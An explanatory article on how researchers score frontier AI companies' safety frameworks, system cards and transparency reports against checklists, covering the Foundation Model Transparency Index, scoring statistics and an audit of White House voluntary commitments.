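# Scoring frontier AI developers' public safety disclosures against a fixed checklist

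## What developers publish and how a checklist scores it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about their models' risks and what they do to limit those risks. Outsiders can rarely see inside the companies, so these documents are often the best evidence they have. Since 2023, several research groups have compared companies by checking each one's documents against the same list of questions and recording which answers appear in the text, much as accounting researchers have long scored annual reports. The result is usually a percentage, and its meaning depends on the kind of document scored and on choices made before scoring began.

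### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), these documents define capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards), commit the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and set out what follows if it has. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds governance, meaning the arrangements that are supposed to keep the company to its own policy. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Twelve companies now have one, most of them following promises they made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and California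 and the European Union have since attached legal duties to these frameworks. A framework isn't tied to a particular model, and the company can revise it at any time. Zhu counts nine versions of Anthropic's.

Developers publish a system card with a particular model, reporting the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. The form grew out of the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that describing the model alone is not enough because risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Developers use the names loosely, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as synonyms. It also notes that developers usually write these documents on an aggressive commercial schedule, with several teams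 contributing.

A transparency report is a set of answers to questions chosen by the organisers of an index or by a legislature. The main voluntary example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 disclosure questions. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and they had four weeks, with up to two more on request. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compiled reports on six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources.

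A company promises future conduct in a framework, and describes what it has done or is doing now in a system card and in most of a transparency report. The same wording can appear in both. "We evaluate every model before release" is a factual claim about one model in a system card, but a promise in a framework. Zhu codes such present-tense sentences in frameworks as commitments of the strongest grade, level with "must" and well above "may".

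### From items to a total

A checklist consists of separate questions, called items. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight broad commitments that companies had already made into 30 items, each a verbatim excerpt. One commitment on societal risk became four items, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead adapted 65 items from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call their benchmark aspirational, and a low score on it may only mean that AI risk management is much younger than aviation's, whereas a low score from Wang and colleagues means that a company has not shown that it kept its promises.

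Scorers must also decide what counts as evidence and set a cutoff date. Wang and colleagues accepted only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A score of 0 therefore means that the scorers did not find sufficient public evidence of a practice, though the company may still follow it. McCaslin and colleagues, whose standard covers the reporting of chemical and biological tests, are stricter. They count an answer only if it appears in the single document under review, even if a test's designers have published the missing figure elsewhere.

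Stelling and colleagues score only companies' frameworks, whereas an earlier edition covered all public documents. They made the change partly for fairness, since companies differ greatly in how much they publish, and partly because an outsider cannot tell whether a practice described in an older document has continued if the current framework does not mention it. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (probing a model for harms without a fixed list of what to look for) in research from 2022. Assessments also go out of date quickly. The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored dates from May 2025, and the company released a new version in February 2026.

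Checklists also differ in the scale they use to score each item. Binary scoring gives an item 0 or 1. Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, chose it for the index's first edition because a narrow yes-or-no criterion leaves less to the scorer's judgement and helps keep items from overlapping. Wang and colleagues followed them, but conceded that binary scoring can be reductive. Graded scoring gives partial credit. McCaslin and colleagues allow 0, 0.5 and 1, and specify what earns a half or full point on each item. Stelling and colleagues use seven levels from 0 to 100%, and Alaga and colleagues propose letters from A to F. Each extra level adds information but also another boundary on which two readers can disagree. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always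 sharp.

Some items will not apply to every company. Wang and colleagues gave credit for watermarking to companies that make no audio or images, which raised those companies' totals. They could instead have left the item out for such companies.

Next, people score, ideally two of them working independently. The share of items on which they give the same score is the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement. For the 2025 index it was 89.4% of 1,300 pairs of company and item. For Wang and colleagues it was 363 pairs out of 480, or 75.6%, and they put much of the disagreement down to the vague wording of the commitments. Such percentages flatter the scorers somewhat, because two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

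κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer awards a point. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Bommasani and colleagues had an A of 85.2% and a kappa of 0.67, which implies that about 55% of the scores would have matched by chance. If both of Wang and colleagues' scorers awarded points at the final average rate of 53%, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa roughly 0.51, which is much weaker than their observed agreement of 75.6% sounds. Chance agreement is even higher on checklists that nearly everybody fails, since two scorers who each award a point at random one time in ten will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which Zhu uses, also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two scorers.

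High agreement between scorers suggests that the scoring instructions are clear, but it isn't evidence that they capture anything important. Not every team measures agreement. The two teams with paired scorers settled their disagreements by discussion, whereas Stelling and colleagues had a single researcher give each item its initial score and two others review all the scores. This helps consistency across companies but doesn't measure how often independent scorers agree.

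Some teams then let the companies respond to their draft scores, which can change the results substantially. In 2025 the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 items, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. The final average was 40.69 out of 100, so this step accounted for nearly a quarter of it. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on the companies' effort, so the total partly measures their willingness to answer the scorers.

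What remains is to weight the items and add up:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

S is the total, sᵢ the score on item i (between 0 and 1), and wᵢ the weight of that item. If all the weights are equal they cancel, and the total is the plain average:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The Transparency Index gives one point for each of 100 binary items, so a topic's weight depends on how many items cover it. In 2025, twelve items concern how the company acquired its data and five concern the model's risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) sets explicit weights, with 25% of the total for safety evaluation and 20% for critical risk. Weights can also nest. Stelling and colleagues give governance a quarter of the total, decision-making a quarter of governance, and protocols for go/no-go decisions a quarter of decision-making, so those protocols count for about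 1.6% of the total. Their item on putting development on hold counts for 3.25%. These weights rest on the authors' judgement of importance, as any such weights must for now.

An average also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade partly because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even if it got an A for everything else. For those who want one number anyway, they raise the possibility of multiplying three weighted category scores together, presumably because a zero in any category then makes the total zero. However, the weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same constant.

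### One passage under three rules

Suppose that an imagined company's framework contains this sentence:

> If testing shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Chief Safety Officer may consider recommending to the Chief Executive that the company delay its release.

The checklist item is whether the framework makes clear who may halt a release. Under a binary rule, the passage scores 1 if it names a person or body involved in the decision, which it does.

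A graded rule might give a quarter point for each of four elements: a named person or body, a trigger, the power to stop the release rather than only advise on it, and a condition for going ahead later. The passage has the first two, so it scores 0.5. A wording penalty could then halve the credit wherever the text leaves the company free to do nothing. "May consider" does, so the score would drop to 0.25.

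Imagine next that the company replaces everything after "the Chief Safety Officer" with "will halt the release".

| Wording | Binary | Graded | Graded with wording penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may consider recommending" a delay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "will halt the release" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The binary rule gives the same score to an officer who can veto a release and an officer who may only consider giving advice. Binary scoring can separate the two if the scorers define the item more strictly. The original passage would have scored 0 on a yes-or-no question about the power to stop a release, so the definition of the item matters as much as the scale.

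The effect of changing an item's weight also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the checklist has two more items, and the company scores 1 for promising to publish its test results and 0 on outside testing. With equal weights and the original passage, its total is 67% under the binary rule, 50% under the graded rule and 42% with the penalty. Tripling the weight of the item on halting releases changes these totals to 80%, 50% and 35%, so the same change raises the company's score under the binary rule and lowers it with the penalty.

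Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary language by judgement, with no fixed formula. They argue that a framework exists to specify practices before the risk materialises, so that others can scrutinise them. Wording such as "may consider" gives others little to scrutinise. They also grant that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled, and that outside audits could provide accountability even where the public wording is discretionary. Their results show how much the strictness of a rule matters when scoring real texts. One item covers a policy of pausing development if the company cannot put the required safeguards in place. Eleven of the twelve frameworks score above zero on this item, so a binary rule satisfied by any mention would pass all eleven, even though only four score 50% and none scores higher.

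### Four things a score might measure

An item that any relevant sentence can satisfy measures *mention*, which is whether the topic comes up. Until 2024 the Transparency Index gave a point for any clear description of several model capabilities, however incomplete, and Wan and colleagues came to think that some of the disclosures it rewarded were useful to no one. The 2025 item requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. This comes closer to measuring *specificity*, which is whether the text is precise enough for someone to check later whether the company did what it wrote. Graded scales and wording penalties also encourage specificity.

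*Delivery* concerns whether the promised report appeared, which a scorer can't determine from the promise itself. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues note, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. A scorer who reads only frameworks would still credit the commitment. Delivery is fairly easy to check when the company promised a public document, but outsiders usually have only the company's word that an internal review took place.

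Finally, *soundness* is whether the practice would keep the risk down. A company can score well for defining its capability thresholds in detail, yet set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect this. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Alaga and colleagues, by contrast, want graders to judge whether a framework would work if the company followed it, and separately whether the company will follow it. They think audits are best suited to both questions because the graders can interview staff and read confidential material. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks as limited so far, with no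 standardised external audits.

A company with careful internal practice but thin documents will score too low, and one with detailed promises but poor follow-through will score too high. It seems plausible that companies with specific commitments also tend to have sounder practices. Stelling and colleagues rely on a similar idea, which they state as an assumption, when they suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety. In the invented example, a scorer can tell from the text that the Chief Safety Officer has a role and that the role is weak, but not whether the officer would ever stop a launch.

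## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: 100 yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they make public about their flagship model. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the index covers frontier developers alongside smaller companies such as Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first edition in October 2023 and have repeated it twice, making it one of the few measures of AI companies that cover several years. One forerunner is Ranking Digital Rights, which ranks technology companies on their privacy and free-expression policies. Safety is a small part of the index, with ten of the 100 items in the 2025 list under the headings of risks and mitigations.

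### How a company earns its score

The 2025 index has 34 upstream items on what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 items cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 downstream items cover who uses it, under what rules and with what effects. Each item has a name, a one-sentence definition and notes on what satisfies it. For 2025 the team also gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each item.

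Two members of the team score every item independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time in 2025, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was roughly 0.75 if both scorers awarded points at the initial average rate of about 31%, compared with 0.67 in 2023, so chance agreement doesn't fully explain the improvement. In 2025 companies had a week to first respond to their draft scores, and many then argued for changes by email and video call before the team finalized the scores.

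A company that explains why it withholds something gets the same 0 as a company that ignores the question. Wan and colleagues report that Google withheld the amount of computing power behind its model, saying the figure could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic used one standard sentence about proprietary information for 27 items.

### What earns a point on risk

One item reads "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" The Foundation Model Transparency Index defines a threshold as the point at which a developer treats a risk as unacceptably high (and might not release the model), moderately high (and does more screening) or low enough for normal use. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point in 2025. A company can earn it whether or not its thresholds are sensible.

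Another question is "Does the developer evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations?" Post-training is the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Eight companies listed the mitigations they apply at this stage, which earns a point on a different question, but only three published a test of whether the mitigations work.

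A third item requires the developer to evaluate the model's risks before release and to publish the evaluations "concurrent with release". IBM met it by putting the results in its transparency report, with scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven kinds of harm, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information. A developer earns another point if outsiders could repeat the evaluation, which since 2025 has required it to release both its code and its prompts.

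The table gives the 2025 scores of six frontier developers on all ten risk and mitigation items. For most of the points, Wan and colleagues name the companies that earned them. The other entries were calculated by subtracting those points from Wan and colleagues' published subtotals.

| Item (shortened) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon | Google | Meta | xAI | All 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
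| Lists the risks it considered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Publishes risk evaluations at release | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Releases code and prompts for them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Names outsiders who evaluated the model before deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Names parties contracted to evaluate risks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists its mitigations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
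| Matches mitigations to risks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Publishes tests of mitigations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Releases code and prompts for those tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes protection against model theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | |

Anthropic and OpenAI earn the same seven points. Neither earns the point for evaluation before deployment, though both name parties they contracted to evaluate risks, so that item presumably requires something more. The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI.

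A developer's overall total is a poor guide to its score on these items. Google's total is 41 and OpenAI's is 35, but OpenAI earns more than twice as many points as Google on risks and mitigations. OpenAI is also ahead on monitoring models after deployment, a group of seven items that includes incident reporting and rewards for people who find flaws. It earns five points there, Anthropic and Amazon four each, Google three, Meta two and xAI none. Google's higher total comes from other items, such as those on how it acquired its training data.

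IBM scores nine out of ten on risks and mitigations, higher than any frontier developer, but the score reflects only what IBM has documented. The evaluation results that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, a small model that predates the Granite 3.3 scored by the index. They cover harms much more ordinary than the severe risks that safety frameworks address. The items give a developer the same credit for evaluating a small risk as for evaluating a catastrophic one.

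### Three editions

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the answers | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public sources | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 57.93 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (scored together), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six | 40.69 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

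The 100 items and the standard for awarding a point stayed the same between the first two editions, so neither can explain the 21-point rise. However, the second edition collected answers differently. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 items each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The new information benefited the public, but companies published much of it only because they were asked. The eight developers in both editions gained an average of 19 points, ranging from 1 for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs.

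Scores on some topics rose partly because the mix of companies changed. The average score on data labour (the people who write and label training data) went from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies had no outside data workers and could earn the points by saying so. The other eleven developers averaged 36%.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the Foundation Model Transparency Index website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues published their paper on that edition in a journal in 2026, so citations of the paper dated 2026 refer to the December 2025 scores.

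### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

The average score fell from 58 to about 41 in the latest results, which the team announced under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Most of that drop disappears when the comparison includes only companies scored both times.

Five developers from the 2024 edition are missing from the 2025 one, including Microsoft and the group that scored highest in 2024. The five averaged 62.6 that year. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. This change in membership would have lowered the overall average considerably even if no company had changed its behaviour. The table below narrows the comparison in steps, using the published scores.

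| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The small average decline in the last row combines very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five companies lost an average of 12, with Meta losing 29 and OpenAI losing 14. The median change was a loss of six points, both for these seven companies and for all nine. The last row also leaves out Anthropic and Mistral because they stopped writing their own reports, which Wan and colleagues reasonably count as a loss of transparency in itself.

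Even the comparison of the same nine companies uses two different checklists. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new items and altered 36 others, so only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Many of the changes, such as the rule on releasing code and prompts, made points harder to earn, but others made them easier. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and a company that lacks a figure (say, the energy its cloud provider used) can earn the point by admitting this and naming the party that has it. The net effect is unclear, though the team's emphasis on raising standards suggests that the new list is harder overall. Scoring one set of reports against both lists would have measured the effect, but Wan and colleagues report no such test.

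The models being scored also changed. The team scored Mistral on an open-weight model, which anyone could download, in 2024 and on a closed model in 2025. Its 37-point fall therefore partly reflects a change in business strategy. Mistral became less open about its flagship, but nobody withdrew the information about the older model.

Better evidence of decline comes from companies that answered a specific question in 2024 but not for their newer model. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text) but no figure in 2025. It also stopped reporting training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but later named no provider. Meta had described the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither a similar description nor a technical report for Llama 4. These cases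 don't depend on an average, but Wan and colleagues chose them to illustrate regression. They don't give a total for the nine unchanged items, which would show how typical the cases are.

There is good evidence that several large developers, especially Meta and OpenAI, disclosed less about their 2025 flagship models than about their earlier ones, but little evidence of a 17-point fall across the industry. The average score on mitigations rose from 31% to 37%, although those two averages also cover different items and companies.

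Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025, and each company's score followed the same pattern. The method of collecting answers changed in 2024 and the list of questions changed in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the companies' transparency changed over time.

### What taking part does to a score

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted agreed to write a report. In 2025, seven of 23 did. The team scored six of the others anyway because it considered them too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. One company told the team it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

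The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25.0. Wan and colleagues' main explanation is that a company can publish things in its report that outsiders could not have found, such as an organisation chart. The results by topic fit this explanation. On 59% of the upstream items, where companies are most secretive, only companies with self-written reports scored a point. The share was 17% for model items and 22% for downstream items. These percentages depend heavily on IBM, though, because it earned every upstream point.

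Outsiders can also miss information that is already public. The team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for the six companies. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 items per company and missed information that the human searchers had found on eight. The team checked the agent's findings for irrelevant material and combined them with its own, but because each search missed so much, both probably missed some of the same information.

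The other explanation is that secretive companies are less likely to take part. To test it, Wan and colleagues looked at six items that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or terms of use, so a search should find any evidence. Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 4.6 points on these items, and the others earned 3.5. The others therefore scored about three-quarters as high on these items, but less than half as high on the whole list. This suggests that both explanations are true and that the first matters more. Six items are too few to measure precisely how much each explanation contributes to the gap, and most of these items are easy. For instance, all 13 companies have published terms of use and a change log.

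Anthropic scored 46 points, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, even though they wrote their own reports and it did not. It did, however, discuss its draft scores extensively with the team. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the average for self-written reports would be 36.5 rather than 54.1. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. If so, part of the apparent effect of cooperation comes from the kind of company that cooperated.

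The questions can also change what they measure. Using evidence up to the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on how they secure their model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies earned the point on protection against theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that their own process prompted. This serves the index's aim of increasing transparency, but it makes scores harder to compare between companies that took part and companies that did not. xAI did not write a report, so its low score shows how little an outsider could find, but not how much the company would have disclosed if it had cooperated.

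### Documentation or openness?

Researchers who build open models raised the most detailed objection to the index within days of its launch. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert (2023) described transparency as "openness in good faith" and argued that the index had redefined the word to suit technology companies. He wrote the full critique with three co-authors, and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published and later revised it.

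EleutherAI argues that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers usually call a model transparent if they can obtain the model, its training data and its evaluation procedures, which let them check the developer's claims. By EleutherAI's count, access to the weights and the data was worth three points out of 100 in the first edition, so a developer that prioritized these things could score as low as 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48% and earned half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, even though OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made GPT-4.

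The critics' main example is BLOOM-Z, an open model from a large research collaboration. They argue that more than ten items made no sense for it. Nobody can count the users of a model that anyone may download, and no company was storing those users' data, yet the model lost points for not publishing policies on such matters. They also list scoring errors. For example, the model received no point for naming the owner of the computers, although the BLOOM-Z paper does so. They rescored the model at 85%. They acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they were hardly neutral.

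The index team's direct reply is available mainly through correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. The team pointed out that releasing a model's weights earns a developer points on six items, including full external access to the model and a change log. EleutherAI had overlooked the point for full access in the first version of its critique and corrected this, but it answered that GPT-4 had earned the other five points without its weights being released. On user data, the team said that a developer could earn the points by stating that it does not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to anticipate and disclaim every such practice.

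In the 2025 paper, the team defines transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least the model's weights. The index is meant to measure only the first, and a developer can have either without the other. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 in 2025, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones, so the index does not seem to penalise openness in general. However, IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, and Writer scored 72 with a closed model.

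Several of the 2025 changes match the critics' complaints, including the stricter rule on reproducibility and the credit for saying that a cloud provider holds the energy figures. The team thanks Lambert and two other outside reviewers for commenting on the new items. Wan and colleagues do not present the changes as a response to the critique. The release of weights is still a single item out of 100.

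Whether outsiders can check a disclosure matters more than the argument over the word "transparency". If a company reports that a mitigation blocks most dangerous requests, outsiders can test the claim if they have the model's weights. Otherwise, they usually have to trust the company or rely on whatever access it grants. The index gives the disclosure the same point in either case. Its reproducibility items are meant to reward claims that others can check, but almost every company fails them.

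EleutherAI also predicted that the index would become "pay-to-win", with large companies hiring staff to write documents that answer each item but have little other value. So far the richest companies have not done this. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 41 in 2025, well behind two much smaller firms, Writer and AI21 Labs. IBM fits the prediction better, since almost all its answers copy the format of the team's examples. But its answers also contain information that most of its competitors keep secret, including that one of its models cost about $10 million to build.

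## Scoring companies against their voluntary commitments

A company can reasonably object that it never agreed to answer the Transparency Index's questions, but it did agree to its own voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in a few pages but mostly gives no test for whether a company has kept them. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later,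 Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories.

### Thirty items from eight promises

Wang and colleagues read hundreds of public documents, some found with an AI search tool. Both scorers had to give a source and a quotation for every score. For items about a particular model, they used the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

They refined the detailed criteria as they scored, when disagreements came up. This kept the criteria close to the evidence, but the scorers could also see which companies a stricter or looser criterion would help. They published a reason for each of the 480 scores, so readers can check whether this influenced the scoring.

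| Commitment (shortened) | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
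| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Membership earned a company two points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, but leaving out both items only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30. A more likely explanation is that the commitments suit companies whose main business is building large models, such as OpenAI,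 better than companies like Palantir and Scale AI, which signed the same text.

### Points that depend on how the rubric reads the promise

Half of the 16 companies make no audio or images and received automatic credit, which inflates the best result in the table. The other eight averaged about 84%. Palantir also received full credit for protecting model weights because, as far as the scorers knew, it was not a frontier developer. Leaving out items that don't apply to a company lowers the overall average from 53% to about 49% and Palantir's score from 47% to 30%.

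The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, and Palantir's score also seems to explain the difference. The published scores average 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets full credit. The eleven companies counted at zero include Palantir, so ten model developers scored zero.

The rubric is stricter than the commitment on rewards for reporting flaws. The White House text lets a company either set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in its AI systems, or add those systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate item. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta took the second option and so scored 50%. Inflection set up a new bounty and lost the other point because it had no existing programme to extend. All five arguably kept the commitment as written. Accepting either option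 for full credit raises the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

The score also depends on which model is assessed. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. Wang and colleagues scored flagships instead, partly because the September version refers to each company's most advanced model. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model, and withheld the point for reporting safety evaluations because the Phi-4 report has no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It's debatable whether Microsoft had promised such results for a model of that size.

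### "Protecting children"

In one sentence of the commitment on societal risks, companies commit "generally" to five things. Wang and colleagues wrote one item for each of the first four, including an item on children that they developed from just the two words "protecting children". They wrote no separate item for the fifth, managing AI's risks proactively.

They had to decide which harm the words refer to. A company could protect children by stopping its model from generating sexual abuse material, or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. Their criterion concerns the first. It covers partnerships with organisations such as Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual exploitation, and services or tools that make AI harder to misuse for such exploitation. A company that only enforced a strict age limit would presumably score zero.

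The scorers also had to decide how much effort was enough to earn a point. Funding outside research does not count, but a partnership usually does, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all earned the point through partnerships. Adobe earned it by checking for known abuse images, with no partnership mentioned.

Finally, Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even where the company also did something contradictory, because this gave them a consistent baseline. Meta, for example, got the point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

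Eleven of the 16 companies passed the item on protecting children, but only two passed the item on empowering trust and safety teams, which comes from the same sentence of the commitments. To pass the second item, a company had to name such a team and show that it had the resources and authority to act. Neither OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee nor Microsoft's responsible AI council qualified. So these scores don't show that companies take child protection more seriously than they take their safety teams. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

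### How much a zero reveals

Because a company may keep a promise in private, how strongly a zero suggests a broken one depends on how likely a company that kept it would be to stay silent. Suppose that companies which broke the promise publish nothing. Then

P(kept | silent) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

where p is the probability, before looking, that the company kept the promise, and q is the probability that a company which kept it would publish nothing. Take p to be 50%. If only one in ten companies that kept the promise would stay silent, silence lowers the probability to about 9%. If nine in ten would, it only falls to 47%, and the scorer has learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but q clearly varies a great deal between the commitments.

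For public reporting, q is zero because the promise was to publish. If the search was thorough and the promise covered the model, a missing report means the company broke its promise. For bounties, q is close to zero, since outsiders need to know about a programme to take part in it. That is why the low bounty scores surprised Wang and colleagues. But some programmes are invitation-only. Cohere mentioned one and got no credit because it had published too little about how the programme worked.

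Information sharing is harder to judge, because a company could have briefed officials every month and still scored zero. To earn the point for sharing with governments, a company needed a lasting arrangement for passing on non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Wang and colleagues defend using public evidence on the grounds that the commitments were supposed to earn the public's trust, which companies can't do by complying in private. The White House text lists trust as one of its three principles. The researchers also found that the companies' own accounts were unreliable. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, though the commitment concerns sharing beyond what is public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying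 that it covered the company's AI systems.

Asking the companies directly gave a similar picture. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä did this for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, and six of the seven original signatories replied. She found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, though her answers also came from the companies.

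The defence is weakest for security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete openness about how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. They reply that at least one company met each of the three security items, which suggests that others could disclose more without losing protection. This is reasonable for these items, because they require little detail. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme, and an attacker would learn hardly anything from that. But the point is also worth less as a result, because a company can earn it without showing that its programme would catch anyone.

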